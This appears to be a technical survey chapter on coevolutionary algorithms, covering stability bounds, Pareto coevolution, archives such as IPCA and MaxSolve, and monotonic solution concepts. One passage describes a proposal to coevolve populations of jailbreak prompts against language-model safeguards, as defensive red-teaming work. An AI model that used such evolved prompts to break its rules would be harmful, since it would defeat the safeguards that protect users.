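A tolerance of one copy in nine is strict, given that a common default for bit strings flips one bit per string on average and leaves only about 14% of pairs unchanged. Another theorem covers any selection method that draws two candidates from each population. If q is below 1/4, then on long enough bit strings with a single solution pair, and with large enough populations, the solution soon all but disappears. The default mutation rate puts q well below 1/4.

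Zero-sum games tolerate more mutation. For these, Benford and Lehre also analyse a tournament algorithm, which draws k candidates and keeps the one with the best worst result against ℓ opponents. It is γ-stable if

q > γ / [(1 − (1 − γ)^k)(1 − (1 − γ)^ℓ)]

With k and ℓ both 10, the right side at γ = 9/16 is about 0.563, so mutation may change one copy in four. That is almost the theoretical limit, because no selection method can be γ-stable on long bit strings with a single solution if q is below γ. The guarantee also applies down to about 1.1% of pairs. Selecting each pair takes 200 encounters, compared with three for PDCoEA.

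Tournament selection does well here but failed on hawk-dove because the equilibria differ. A tournament favors the fitter strategy just as strongly however small its advantage. This disrupts a balance between two strategies, but it helps the population converge when everyone should play the same one.

The theorems apply to poor equilibria as well as good ones. In the climbing game, the team worth 7 is also a strict equilibrium, so PDCoEA's guarantee covers it too. If mutation is weak enough, then once three quarters of each population play action 2, a large population will very probably stay there for an exponentially long time.

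### Testing the stability bounds

Benford and Lehre tested both algorithms on three zero-sum games, with populations of 10,000. The games were Bilinear, a randomly generated version with many dimensions, and a game adapted from one that other researchers built to be hard for a pair of learning algorithms. Each game has one strict equilibrium, which they knew in advance and could plant in the starting populations. For many combinations of γ and q, they ran 25 trials and recorded how often the share of equilibrium pairs stayed above its starting level.

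In every case, the observed boundary between stable and unstable settings fell between the two theoretical lines, and its position differed from game to game. Benford and Lehre take this to mean that the gap between the lines reflects real differences between games rather than imprecise bounds in the proofs, though they haven't proved it.

The trials lasted 400,000 payoff evaluations. If each PDCoEA selection uses three evaluations, that covers only about 13 generations, far short of exponential time. The test is still reasonable, because chance fluctuations are small in a population of 10,000 and even a few generations show whether the share is rising or falling. However, it can't detect a slow loss.

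They also acknowledge that their method of testing works only if somebody already knows the solution. They leave other solution concepts, including maximin in games that aren't zero-sum, to later work. The limit they consider most important is that none of the general guarantees extends down to γ = 0, so none ensures that a single copy of the equilibrium will spread, though they did observe this in some games.

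Stability also helps limit regret over a whole run. Regret here means the total that the two players could have gained if each had known the other's moves in advance and played the best fixed reply, which is different from the regret in minimax regret. Suppose the algorithm outputs the individuals with the best worst-case results in the current populations. In a zero-sum game with a single equilibrium pair, it outputs that pair whenever both halves are present. If the algorithm is γ-stable and reaches a share γ of equilibrium pairs within an expected τ generations from any start, its long-run average regret is at most τe^(−cλ) for some positive c, because losses of the equilibrium are exponentially rare and each takes about τ generations to repair.

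Lin proves a regret bound that also covers games whose only equilibrium is a mixture. His algorithm estimates every cell in the payoff table and adds a random bonus that tends to be larger for cells it has seldom tried. It then computes the mixture with the best worst-case payoff on the altered table, and switches to it only if it beats the current mixture on that table. Selection acts on whole mixtures, so the algorithm doesn't have to hold shares in balance.

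With m moves per player and payoffs between 0 and 1, the expected shortfall from the equilibrium value over T rounds is at most 2√(2kTm² ln(2T²m²)), for any constant k of at least 8. The average shortfall per round therefore tends to zero, but even with three moves the bound is informative only after about 12,500 rounds. In Lin's experiments, the algorithm outperformed three standard learning algorithms. However, it needs the full table, which has about 10^12 cells for strings of only 20 bits, while the algorithms that Benford and Lehre study store only their current populations.

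## Pareto coevolution: every test as a separate objective

Expected utility, maximin and Nash equilibrium each combine a learner's outcomes on different tests into a single number. In 2001, Ficici and Pollack in one paper and Noble and Watson in another proposed *Pareto coevolution*, which keeps the outcomes separate by treating every test as its own objective. De Jong's *The challenge of accurate evaluation* traces the idea to multi-objective optimization, which deals with objectives that can conflict, such as a car's price and its safety.

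Learner a dominates learner b on a set of tests E if

G(a, e) ≥ G(b, e) for every e in E, and

G(a, e) > G(b, e) for at least one e in E.

The solution is the Pareto set. A learner in it may lose to another on most tests, as long as it does better on at least one.

In rock-paper-scissors, each move beats an opponent that neither of the other moves beats. None dominates another, so all three are solutions, as they are in *Solution as Set of Maximal Candidates*. The Nash equilibrium uses the same three moves but assigns them probabilities. If rock's win over scissors counted double, the equilibrium would put half its weight on paper and a quarter on each of the others. The Pareto set would stay the same, because dominance depends only on which of two outcomes on the same test is higher, not by how much. But the set doesn't specify how to play, and someone who picks rock from it and plays it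 every time will still lose to paper.

### What makes a test worth keeping

Hillis's parasites earned points for the inputs that a network failed to sort. Under the Pareto concept, though, a test that every learner fails is as useless as one that every learner passes, because neither can affect which learner dominates which. A useful test gives one learner a higher outcome than another. A test on which a scores higher than b makes a different distinction from one on which b scores higher than a.

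If k out of n learners pass a pass-or-fail test, it makes k(n − k) distinctions. With 100 learners, that is 2,500 for a test that half of them pass, 99 for a test that only one passes and 0 for a test that none passes. But the number of distinctions isn't a sufficient guide to a test's value, as the four learners and four tests from the first example in this subject show:

| Test | Learners that pass | Distinctions |
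|---|---|---|
| T1 | L1, L2, L4 | L1, L2 and L4 over L3 |
| T2 | L1, L2 | L1 and L2 over L3 and L4 |
| T3 | L1, L4 | L1 and L4 over L2 and L3 |
| T4 | L3 | L3 over L1, L2 and L4 |

T1 and T4 make three distinctions each. T2 and T3 together make all of T1's, so dropping T1 leaves the dominance relations unchanged. No other test makes any of T4's. The Pareto set is {L1, L3} with all four tests, but if T4 is dropped, L3 fails every remaining test and the other three dominate it.

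If learner a dominates learner b on the full set of tests, then a does at least as well as b on any selection of them, so a poor selection can at worst make the two look tied. But a poor selection can easily make a learner look dominated when it isn't, and the algorithm may then discard the only learner with a particular ability.

### Ideal evaluation

There are usually too many tests to use them all as objectives. De Jong and Pollack proved in *Learning the Ideal Evaluation Function* that a limited set is enough. They assume that learners differ on underlying objectives that the algorithm can't see, such as a chess player's skill in openings and endings. The ideal evaluation would compare learners by dominance on those objectives.

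The proof's one condition is that, for any learners a and b, a is higher than b on some underlying objective exactly when a does better than b on some possible test. The full set of tests then reveals every real difference between learners without showing any false ones.

A *complete evaluation set* for a given group of learners is a set of tests that makes every distinction between them that any possible test makes. The theorem is that dominance on a complete evaluation set is the same as dominance on the underlying objectives. The proof is short:

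1. Suppose a dominates b on the complete set, but b is higher on some underlying objective.
2. By the condition, some possible test gives b a better outcome than a.
3. Because the set is complete, it contains a test that does so too. This contradicts the assumption that a dominates b on the set, so a must be at least as high as b on every objective.
4. Since a does better than b on some test in the set, the condition also implies that a is higher on some objective. Therefore a dominates b on the objectives.

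The converse follows in the same way.

The set can be small because it needs at most one test per distinction, and there are at most n(n − 1) distinctions among n learners. For 100 of the 149-cell automata, 9,900 of the roughly 7 × 10^44 possible starting strings would be enough.

The theorem applies to poker even if we doubt that skill at the game breaks down into underlying objectives, because we can let each possible test be an underlying objective. The theorem's condition then holds automatically, so a complete set orders the learners exactly as all the tests together would.

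The theorem doesn't provide a way to recognize a complete set, because confirming that no further distinction exists would require ruling out every untried test. De Jong and Pollack therefore guarantee only that an algorithm will eventually have a complete set if it generates every possible test with some probability and keeps each one that makes a new distinction. The set is also complete only for the learners it was built for, so the next generation may need new tests.

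Showing that neither of two learners, a and b, dominates the other takes far fewer encounters. It requires only one test on which a does better and one on which b does, so four encounters, with each learner facing both tests, can be enough however many tests remain. Service and Tauritz based their proof of free lunches in Pareto coevolution on certifying dominance and non-dominance in this way.

### DELPHI and the compare-on-one game

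De Jong and Pollack turned the theorem into an algorithm called DELPHI. It keeps 50 learners and 50 tests, and each generation goes as follows:

1. The algorithm creates 50 new learners and 50 new tests by mutation.
2. It runs all 100 learners on all 100 tests and records which distinctions each test makes.
3. A new test replaces its parent if it makes every distinction the parent makes and at least one more. It can't replace any other test.
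4. A new learner replaces an existing learner if it dominates that learner on the tests.

A new learner must do more than be non-dominated to be accepted. De Jong and Pollack found in preliminary experiments that accepting any non-dominated learner could make the learners worse.

They tested DELPHI on games in which learners and tests are both lists of numbers, one per dimension. The aim is to raise every number in a learner's list, but the algorithm receives only wins and losses. In *compare-on-one*, the learner wins if its number is at least as high as the test's in the dimension where the test's number is highest. For example, the learner (5, 2) beats the test (4, 1) because 5 is higher than 4, but loses to (1, 3) because 2 is lower than 3.

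Learners easily overspecialize in this game. Suppose every remaining test has its highest number in the first dimension, and one of them is (5.02, 1). Mutation turns the learner (5, 2) into (5.04, 1.88). The offspring beats a test that its parent lost to, so it dominates the parent even though it is worse in the second dimension, which no remaining test measures. After many such replacements, learners are excellent in the first dimension and very poor in the second. A single test such as (0, 2) would prevent the replacement, because the parent beats it and the offspring doesn't.

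In the hardest version, with five dimensions, each mutation changed two numbers by amounts between −0.15 and 0.05. Three quarters of such changes are decreases, so 86% of the mutations that raised one number lowered another. De Jong and Pollack averaged 100 runs of 1,000 generations and measured progress by the learners' lowest number, which stops rising if they neglect a dimension. DELPHI made steady progress, as did a variant in which new learners, like new tests, could replace only their parents. Two other variants got worse, one that let a new test replace any test it dominated and one that divided the credit for a distinction among the tests that made it.

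All four methods used tests as objectives for the learners and distinctions as objectives for the tests, so the right solution concept was not enough. Letting a test replace only its parent probably helps because it stops one successful family of tests from crowding out the others.

DELPHI also doesn't fully implement the Pareto concept. In the A, B, C, D table, C would never enter a population containing only copies of A, because C doesn't dominate A, even though both belong to the Pareto set. De Jong and Pollack say their replacement rule is sufficient when a global optimum exists, and refer readers to other methods for spreading learners across a trade-off. Compare-on-one has no such trade-off, because its rules allow a learner to be high in every dimension at once.

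### Many tests, few skills

In a further experiment, de Jong and Pollack rotated a two-dimensional version of compare-on-one by 30 degrees, so that the underlying objectives no longer matched the numbers that mutation changed. The tests still ended up roughly along the rotated axes, so their alignment with the underlying objectives did not depend on the encoding.

Bucci, Pollack and de Jong (2004), in *Automated Extraction of Problem Structure*, defined this idea precisely for pass-or-fail tests. An *axis* is a sequence of tests of increasing difficulty, in which each test fails every learner that the one before it fails, and at least one more. A learner passes the tests on an axis up to some point, which is its position, and fails the rest. A set of axes is a coordinate system if comparing positions on every axis orders the learners the same way as comparing outcomes on every test. The problem's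 *dimension* is the smallest number of axes in any coordinate system for it.

In this invented example, five chess tests reduce to two axes, openings and endings:

| | Easy opening | Hard opening | Easy ending | Hard ending | Both easy parts | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (2, 0) |
| M2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| M3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | (0, 2) |
| M4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) |

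The positions show that M1 and M2 dominate M4, and that M3 doesn't. The fifth test requires a learner to handle the easy opening and the easy ending in the same game, so its result follows from the other columns and adds no information. However, it can't share an axis with the hard opening, because M1 passes the hard opening and fails the combined test, while M2 does the reverse. It can't share an axis with the hard ending either, because M3 passes the hard ending and fails the combined test, while M2 does the reverse. An algorithm that fails to recognize the fifth test as a combination will add a third axis for it.

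Jaśkowski and Krawiec, in *Coordinate System Archive for Coevolution*, discuss a small version of Nim with one pile of one stick and another of three. The game has 144 strategies. Merging those that always produce the same outcomes leaves six strategies for the first player (the learners) and nine for the second player (the tests). Two axes containing four tests in total preserve the whole ordering of the learners, while sorting all nine tests into sequences of increasing difficulty takes three axes.

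Finding the axes takes computation beyond that needed to run the encounters. Bucci and colleagues had no efficient method for finding the smallest number of axes, so they used a shortcut. Their algorithm sorts the tests by how many learners fail them and removes any test whose failures are exactly those of two other tests combined. It then adds each remaining test to an existing axis, or starts a new axis if the test doesn't fit. Looking for combinations means checking every group of three tests, so doubling the number of tests makes this step take about eight times as much work.

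They applied the shortcut to populations from a coevolutionary algorithm, using games with known dimensions. On compare-on-one, the estimates were close for every dimension from 1 to 16. On a game in which a learner has to match the test in every dimension at once, the estimates were consistently too high. This is probably because most tests in this game are combinations, like the fifth chess test, and the algorithm can remove a combination only if the population also contains the simpler tests that make it up.

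Jaśkowski and Krawiec's archive, COSA, uses axes to decide which individuals to keep. It keeps every non-dominated learner. To choose tests, it first arranges them into as few difficulty sequences as possible, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of tests. It then looks for one test from each sequence, each as hard as possible while a single learner still passes them all. It tries the learners whose weakest skill is strongest first, which favors balanced learners over specialists. If no learner passes a suitable set, COSA keeps all the tests. Finally, it adds a few learners and tests to preserve the distinctions among those it has kept.

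On compare-on-one with two, three and five dimensions, COSA produced learners whose lowest number was higher than that of learners from two earlier archives, including IPCA, de Jong's archive with a guarantee of progress. Each run was limited to a million encounters. COSA's archive stayed small, so it used fewer encounters per generation and ran for more generations. With three dimensions it averaged 928, compared with 344 for IPCA. But compare-on-one suits COSA well, because it consists of exactly the kind of axes that COSA looks for. Jaśkowski and Krawiec leave open whether many real problems are like it.

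### The price of keeping every trade-off

The Pareto concept has the advantage of using all the information in the outcome table. Jaśkowski, Liskowski and colleagues point out that averaging can make different learners look the same. For example, L2 and L4 both average 0.50, although each passes a test that the other fails. De Jong, in *The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive*, adds that a learner with a lower total may be valuable because it passes tests that the top scorer fails, and that such differences help the search explore a varied set of learners.

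Pareto coevolution also lets the designer put off deciding how to combine the test results. Whatever positive weights the designer eventually gives the tests, a learner with the best weighted average will be in the Pareto set. So will at least one learner with the best worst case. In the A, B, C, D table, the Pareto set contains both A, which has the best uniform average, and B, which has the best worst case. A designer who doesn't yet know whether the average or the worst case matters more can safely discard D, provided mixtures of tests or later discoveries don't add new objectives.

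Someone must still choose from the non-dominated set, which may contain most of the learners. Suppose there are 100 learners whose outcomes on different tests are unrelated, with no ties. On two tests, about five of them will be non-dominated on average. On ten tests, the chance that one given learner dominates another is 1 in 1,024, so on average at least 90 will be non-dominated. Selection then has almost no basis for preferring one learner to another, much as in disengagement, even though their outcomes differ.

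Because real outcomes are related, a thousand tests can lie along two axes and act like two objectives. Even two objectives can be too many if the skills trade off against each other. M1, M2 and M3 are all non-dominated because each gives up some skill in endings for skill in openings, or the reverse.

Another weakness is that a single odd test can put a poor learner in the Pareto set. If the A, B, C, D table gains a test on which D scores 9 and the others score 0, D joins the set, no matter how rarely that test comes up. Using fewer objectives can limit this problem. Liskowski and Krawiec do this in *Discovery of Implicit Objectives by Compression of Interaction Matrix in Test-Based Problems* by compressing the outcome table, which is a compromise between a single average and one objective for every test.

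### Several scores from one encounter

Some recent work also combines coevolution with Pareto sets but uses different objectives. Raj and Deb (2026), in *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution*, describe a method that Guha and colleagues developed for simulated wargames. Each match between an attacking and a defending strategy gives each side two scores. Every attacker meets every defender, and the algorithm aggregates each strategy's two scores over all its opponents. The Pareto set contains the strategies with the best trade-offs between the two aggregate scores. The two populations take turns evolving, and one stays fixed while the other evolves.

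Raj and Deb propose using the same method on AI agents, with one population of prompts meant to make a language model break its rules and another of safeguards meant to prevent this. They argue for the idea but report no experiments. A safeguard has two conflicting aims, to block harmful requests and to avoid refusing harmless ones, and a Pareto set would keep the good compromises between them.

An algorithm that uses the average block rate as one objective wouldn't necessarily keep safeguards that are good against different attacks. Suppose safeguard S blocks 90% of attacks of one type and 10% of another, safeguard R does the reverse, and both refuse 5% of harmless requests. If 60% of the current attacks are of the first type, S blocks 58% on average and R blocks 42%. S then dominates R, and the algorithm may discard the only good defense against the second type. With each attack as a separate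 objective, both would stay.

Raj and Deb rightly argue that aggregating over opponents stops a strategy from succeeding just by exploiting one opponent. But they also object to combining several criteria into one score because they consider the choice of weights subjective. An average over opponents also has weights, and the current mix of attacks determines them.

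## Monotonic progress and the archives for Pareto sets and expected utility

If an algorithm kept every individual it encountered, its weights would no longer change with the current population. But its memory would still depend on what the search had found so far, and it could still replace a good answer with a worse one. Ficici (2005), in *Monotonic solution concepts in coevolution*, studied this idealized algorithm, which periodically reports the best solution it has found. Even a small example shows his finding that steady improvement depends on the solution concept.

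### When a rejected answer comes back

In the earlier table, learner A scores 9 on tests t1 and t2 and 0 on t3, B scores 4 on all three, and C scores 0 on t1 and t2 and 9 on t3. Suppose the search discovers the tests a few at a time. Two different tests are twins if they give every learner the same outcome.

With only t1 known, A has the highest average. After the search finds t3 and a twin of it, C has the highest average at 6, against 4 for B and 3 for A. After it finds t2 and a twin of that, A is highest again at 5.4, against 4 for B and 3.6 for C. The algorithm has reported A, then C, then A again, even though it discarded nothing and each report was correct for the tests known at the time.

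Maximizing the worst outcome has the same problem. A leads when t1 is the only test. Adding t3 lowers A's worst outcome to 0, so B leads with a worst outcome of 4. If the next test gives A 5 and all the others −1, A leads again, because its worst outcome is still 0 and theirs is now −1.

The algorithm rejects a Nash equilibrium only when one player has found a better reply to the other's strategy. That reply stays in memory, so the rejected pair of strategies can never again be an equilibrium.

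This applies only to the pair of strategies as a whole, so one side's strategy can return after being dropped. With t1 alone, the equilibrium is A against t1. Adding t3 forces the learners' side to mix A and C. If the search then finds a test that gives A −1 and the others −2, the equilibrium is A against that test, and the learners' side is back to always playing A. In a symmetric game where both players use the same mixture, a dropped strategy can't return in this way.

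The same reasoning sorts the other concepts:

| Solution concept | Can a rejected answer return? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Best on every test | No | The rival that did better on some test is still known |
| Best team (cooperative) | No | The better team is still known |
| Maximum expected utility | Yes | New tests change the averages |
| Best worst case | Yes | New tests can lower the rivals' worst outcomes |
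| Nash equilibrium | No, as a whole pair | The better reply is still available |
| Pareto set | Only through ties | New tests can break a tie, first one way and then the other |

A learner can leave the Pareto set and later return. For example, suppose learners X and Y are both in the set and have identical outcomes so far. A new test that only X passes removes Y, and a later test that only Y passes brings Y back. If no two learners have identical outcomes, the set as a whole can't return to an earlier state, because once each of two learners has done better than the other on some test, neither can ever dominate the other.

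### Ficici's preference relation

To judge whether a new report is better than the last one without assuming a fitness function, Ficici defined a *weak preference* relation that uses only the solution concept. It prefers α to β if every context (set of individuals under consideration) in which β is a solution is part of a larger context in which α is a solution. Loosely, whenever β is a solution, learning about more individuals can make α one. Service used the same relation to compare answers in his work on free lunches.

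Suppose nothing exists besides A, B, C and the five tests above. A has the best average in the full context, which contains every context where C has the best average, so A is preferred to C. C is not preferred to A, because no context is larger than the full one. The reports A, C, A therefore go down and then up in the preference order.

The conventional algorithm's solution concept is, in effect, the best score against the individuals at hand. It fails this standard, and Ficici contrasted it with Nash equilibrium, the game-theoretic concept. According to Jung and Rowe (2013), in *Convergence of preference functions*, he had to adapt the definition of dominance for the Pareto set. In his version, the order in which the tests were run decides between learners that tie. Jung and Rowe object that this does not work if two populations merge or share information, because their tests have no common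 order.

*Thoughts on solution concepts* (2007) shows that weak preference between answers can be rewritten as a comparison of sets. We can picture each answer's set as all the states of knowledge in which that answer is accepted or could still become accepted as more is learned. One answer is at least as good as another if its set contains the other's.

Suppose the algorithm has dropped x for y, and x can never return. The current state of knowledge is then in y's collection but not in x's, so x is not at least as good as y. This is Jung and Rowe's theorem. It guarantees that the change from x to y is not a step back, but the change may not be a step forward either, because x and y may be incomparable.

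The relation also does not rank equilibria by payoff. In the climbing game, the team worth 7 and the team worth 11 are both equilibria of the full game, so weak preference ranks neither above the other. An algorithm could report the team worth 7 forever without its output getting worse under the relation.

### Permanent rejection and settling down

Ficici called solution concepts with permanent rejection *monotonic*. Jung and Rowe prefer *convex*, because mathematicians already use "monotone" for something else. In their notation, f(a) is the set of answers preferred when the state of knowledge is a, and f is convex if

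f(a) ∩ f(c) ⊆ f(b) whenever a ≤ b ≤ c

where a ≤ b means that b contains at least as much information as a. An answer that is accepted early and accepted late must also be accepted in between.

In a finite problem, the answer under any of these concepts settles once the algorithm has all the information, and convexity affects only the answers before that point. Ficici assumed finite sets. Jung and Rowe dropped that assumption and found that permanent rejection then does not guarantee that the answer settles.

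Even a concept with both properties can behave oddly. In one of their examples, the players are the whole numbers, the larger number wins, and the concept selects unbeaten players. A beaten number stays beaten, so the concept is convex. It also converges, because every number eventually meets a larger one and is then permanently excluded. Exactly one player is unbeaten at every finite stage, but the concept converges to the empty set because there is no largest number.

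With finitely many learners, the Pareto set eventually stops changing, even if there are infinitely many tests, because one or two tests are enough to permanently settle each comparison between two learners. Until then, rejected learners may return to the set.

A preference based on worst-case scores may never settle. Jung and Rowe consider two identical objects that both score n on test n, where lower is better. If the objects are tested unevenly, whichever has faced the harder test looks worse. If they take turns facing a harder test than any before, the preference switches forever. The same happens when scores are bounded, for example when the score on test n is 1 − 1/n.

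Another concept with both properties accepts every learner whose outcomes so far all reach a fixed threshold, so one lower outcome excludes a learner permanently. With a threshold of 4, A and B are accepted after t1, A is excluded after t3, and B remains. However, the designer must choose the threshold, and if it is 5, no learner in the table reaches it on every test.

### What an archive has to guarantee

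Real algorithms can't keep every individual they generate, or at least can't test each new one against all of them. De Jong distinguishes two ways to guarantee progress despite this limit. One is to make evaluation so accurate that selection never favors a worse learner, which was the idea behind DELPHI. The other is to keep an *archive*, a store of past individuals, separate from the populations, that holds the current approximation of the solution. The *generator* is the search process that supplies the archive with new individuals.

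An archive can't create progress if the generator never finds anything better. It is meant to prevent regress by accepting only changes that are improvements in some respect.

Most archives in the literature don't achieve this. They store the best learners of past generations and use them as opponents, as the Hall of Fame does. These learners were selected because they performed well, which doesn't mean they are useful for distinguishing between other learners.

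Rosin's covering competitive algorithm alternates between finding a first player that beats every archived second player and finding a second player that beats every archived first player. With an unlimited archive, this guarantees steady progress, but only as long as such a player exists. In the first example table, no learner passes both T1 and T4, so once both tests are in the archive, an algorithm that requires a learner to pass every archived test can make no further progress.

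De Jong wanted a guarantee that allows for trade-offs. He assumes pass-or-fail tests and says that a learner *solves* a set of tests if it passes every test in the set. Let L_t and T_t be the archived learners and tests at time t. *Monotonic progress* requires two things for every later time t′:

1. If some learner in L_t solves a set of tests drawn from T_t, then some learner in L_t′ solves that set too.
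2. Some set of tests drawn from T_t′ is solved by a learner in L_t′ and by no learner in L_t.

The first condition rules out regress, and the second ensures that each change adds something. Both concern what a single learner can do. In the chess example, M1 passes both opening tests and M3 passes both ending tests, but only M2 passes the easy opening and the easy ending. An archive that replaced M2 with M1 and M3 would violate the first condition, because no remaining learner would pass that pair of tests.

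### How IPCA works

de Jong's Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive, or IPCA, starts with no learners and no tests and then repeats these steps:

1. Remove every archived learner that another archived learner dominates on the archived tests.
2. Get new learners and new tests from the generator.
3. Add the useful new tests to the archive.
4. Check each new learner against the enlarged test archive, and add it if it is useful.
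5. If at least one learner got in, move from time t to t + 1.

A new learner is *useful* if no archived learner dominates it and none has exactly the same outcomes on the archived tests. A new test is useful if it is needed to show that some new learner is useful. The algorithm also marks a new test and a new learner as useful if the test defeats the learner and no archived test does.

To illustrate the check with the first example table, suppose the archive holds L1 and T1, which L1 passes. The generator submits L3, T2 and T4. L3 fails T1, so L1 dominates it on the current tests. Adding T2 doesn't change this, because L1 passes T2 and L3 fails it. But L3 passes T4 and L1 fails it, so the archive adds T4 and L3 and leaves out T2. If L2 arrives next, the archive rejects it because it has the same outcomes as L1 on T1 and T4.

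Before the change, the archive could solve {T1}. Now L1 solves {T1} and L3 solves {T4}, which is progress by both parts of the definition.

Because the archive rejects exact ties, it is meant to hold one learner for each pattern of outcomes, not every member of the Pareto set. When two learners tie, the first to arrive stays, much as in Ficici's adaptation of dominance.

### The proof

It is enough to show that both conditions hold from one step to the next, since the first then carries every gain forward.

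For the first condition, suppose L passes every test in some set of archived tests. If L stays in the archive, the condition holds. The archive removes L only when some L′ dominates it on the archived tests, so L′ also passes every test in the set. If L′ is later removed, its replacement passes them too. The argument requires the tests to stay in the archive, because L′ has to match L on all of them.

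For the second condition, time advances only when a new learner N enters the archive. Consider the set of all archived tests that N passes. If an old learner passed all of these, it would do at least as well as N on every archived test. It would then either dominate N or tie with it, and the usefulness check rules out both cases. So N solves this set and no old learner does.

If there are finitely many possible learners and tests, and the generator produces each with nonzero probability, IPCA eventually reaches the Pareto front over all possible tests.

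### Why the archive can't drop old tests

The proof needs every archived test, which is expensive. De Jong considered two ways to save space and showed that neither keeps the guarantee.

The first is to treat the tests like the learners and keep only the non-dominated ones, where a test gains by defeating learners. Suppose the archive holds learner L1 and tests T1 and T4. L1 passes T1 but fails T4, so T4 dominates T1 and the archive drops T1. Then learner L3 arrives, which passes T4 but fails T1. Because T4 is the only test left, L3 dominates L1 and replaces it, and the archive no longer has a learner that passes T1. If the archive had kept both tests, it would have kept both learners.

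The second is to keep several layers of learners. The first layer contains the non-dominated learners, the second contains those that would be non-dominated if the first were removed, and so on. The archive also keeps the tests that separate one layer from the next and those that separate learners within a layer.

No fixed number of layers is enough. Here is the counterexample with two:

1. P1 passes test q1, P2 passes q1 and q2, and P3 passes q1, q2 and q3. P3 forms the first layer and P2 the second, so P1 goes.
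2. Both remaining learners pass q1 and q2. These tests no longer separate anyone, so they go too, leaving q3.
3. P4 arrives with a new test, q4. It passes q3 and q4 but would fail q1. It goes to the top, which pushes out P2, and q3 no longer separates the survivors.
4. P5 arrives with q5 and passes q4 and q5, and it too would fail q1. P3 goes.

P3 was the last learner able to pass q1. At each step the new learner was better on every test still in the archive, so the algorithm could not detect the loss. With n layers, n such arrivals have the same effect.

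### IPCA on a harder version of compare-on-one

De Jong tested IPCA on compare-on-one, the version of the numbers game in which each test checks a learner only in the test's highest dimension. He used three dimensions. To make the game harder, he rounded every number down to a multiple of 0.25 before comparing, and had each mutation add a random amount between −0.15 and 0.1, so 60% of mutations were decreases. He measured progress by a learner's lowest number and averaged the results over 50 runs of 10,000 generations each.

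Rounding is a serious problem for DELPHI, which accepts a new learner only if it dominates an old one. A learner that has just crossed a multiple of 0.25 is at most 0.1 above it, so it is at least 0.15 short of the next. Covering that distance takes at least two mutations, but the first leaves the rounded number unchanged, so the offspring ties with its parent and DELPHI rejects it. DELPHI made steady progress on the ordinary game but failed on the rounded one, even when half of the offspring came from crossover.

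IPCA made reliable progress on both, though it was slower than DELPHI on the ordinary game. Its archive also rejects ties, but its generator can accept them. The generator kept separate populations of ten learners and ten tests and replaced members fairly freely, so a learner could go through several changes that made no visible difference, and the archive kept whatever turned out to be better.

Two controls support this explanation. One was the same generator without the archive, and the other was a standard competitive algorithm in which tests scored by defeating learners. Both quickly got worse. The first control is more informative, although removing the archive also removed the source of some of the generator's parents.

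The learner archive stayed small, but the test archive grew throughout the run, so evaluating each new learner took more and more tests. De Jong's plots don't show this extra computation because they measure progress against generations. The earlier comparison with COSA counted encounters, and IPCA completed far fewer generations than COSA in the same number of encounters.

### LAPCA's smaller archive

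LAPCA, de Jong's follow-up to IPCA, is an archive that keeps a fixed number of layers of learners and the tests that separate them. It can regress, but on the rounded compare-on-one game it made sustained progress with small, stable archives of both learners and tests.

As the counterexample shows, the archive loses an old ability only after a run of newcomers that all lack it and all go to the top. Adding layers lengthens the run required, which makes the loss less likely but takes more storage and more encounters. Limiting the number of layers doesn't limit how many learners each one holds. If most learners don't dominate one another, as with the unrelated outcomes discussed under Pareto coevolution, the first layer alone can hold nearly all of them.

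A designer can't tell from success in one game how many layers another problem needs. De Jong left open how to limit the archives with the least loss of reliability.

### MaxSolve

In 2005, de Jong introduced MaxSolve, an archive that guarantees monotonic progress for maximum expected utility. For pass-or-fail tests of equal weight, a simplified version of the method works like this:

1. The generator submits new learners and tests, and the archive runs the encounters it lacks.
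2. The archive counts how many of its tests each learner passes.
3. It keeps the learners with the highest counts, up to a preset number.
4. It drops any test that none of these learners passes, since such a test adds nothing to their counts.

The top learner's count never falls. A new test either adds one to a learner's count or leaves it unchanged, and a new learner replaces the top learner only if its count is higher. Step 4 doesn't lower the top learner's count because it removes only tests that the top learner fails.

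De Jong found MaxSolve more efficient than IPCA for a range of settings on one test problem. MaxSolve's task is easier because it doesn't have to preserve every trade-off.

Limiting the archive's size can still remove useful opponents. Nolfi and Pagliuca describe MaxSolve as removing dominated and redundant opponents to stay within its size limit, and point out that the dominance criterion works for transitive problems. If superiority is transitive and A beats B and B beats C, a learner that can handle A can presumably handle the other two, so dropping B and C loses little. In rock-paper-scissors, which is not transitive, dropping rock because paper beats it would remove the only opponent that beats scissors.

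Maxsolve*, the version for predators and prey, therefore uses a different rule. It divides past opponents into ten groups by phase of the run and computes each archived robot's average score against each group. A robot becomes a candidate for removal only if another does at least as well against every group.

### Why MaxSolve doesn't contradict Ficici

De Jong guarantees monotonic progress for expected utility, although expected utility doesn't allow it by Ficici's standard. Both are right because they measure different things.

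In the earlier example, where the tests arrived a few at a time, we now count an outcome of 9 as a pass and anything lower as a fail, so B passes nothing. We assume the archive has room for both A and C.

| Tests known | Passed by A | Passed by C | Reported learner | Its count | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | 1 | 0 | A | 1 | 100% |
| t1, t3 and its twin | 1 | 2 | C | 2 | 67% |
| All five | 3 | 2 | A | 3 | 60% |

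MaxSolve measures progress by the count, which rises from 1 to 2 to 3. Ficici's relation compares the reported learners, which change from A to C and back to A. Over all five tests, A passes 60% and C passes 40%, so at the second step the archive replaced the better learner with the worse one even though the count rose.

The count is a natural choice for a guarantee because the share can't be guaranteed to improve. The reported share fell at every step here because the search kept finding tests that the leader failed. The guarantee therefore doesn't mean that each reported learner has a higher expected utility than the last, though a designer who hears that MaxSolve improves monotonically might reasonably think so.

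The two measures agree at the end, provided the archive then holds every test that matters. A tight size limit can prevent that. If the simplified archive has room for only one learner, C replaces A at the second step, and the archive drops t1 because C fails it. When t2 and its twin arrive, the archive drops them for the same reason. A can regain its place only if it reappears together with t1, t2 and the twin, because it needs three passes to beat C's two.

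IPCA's definition is closer to Ficici's. It refers to particular sets of tests rather than the number of tests, so an archive can't make up for losing one ability by gaining two others.

### Limits of the guarantees

Both guarantees cover only the tests in the archive. Nolfi and Pagliuca distinguish three kinds of progress: local, against current opponents; historical, against opponents from earlier generations; and global, against all possible opponents. IPCA guarantees a strict form of historical progress. Until the search finds T4, IPCA will reject L3 as worse than L1, or delete L3 if it is already in the archive.

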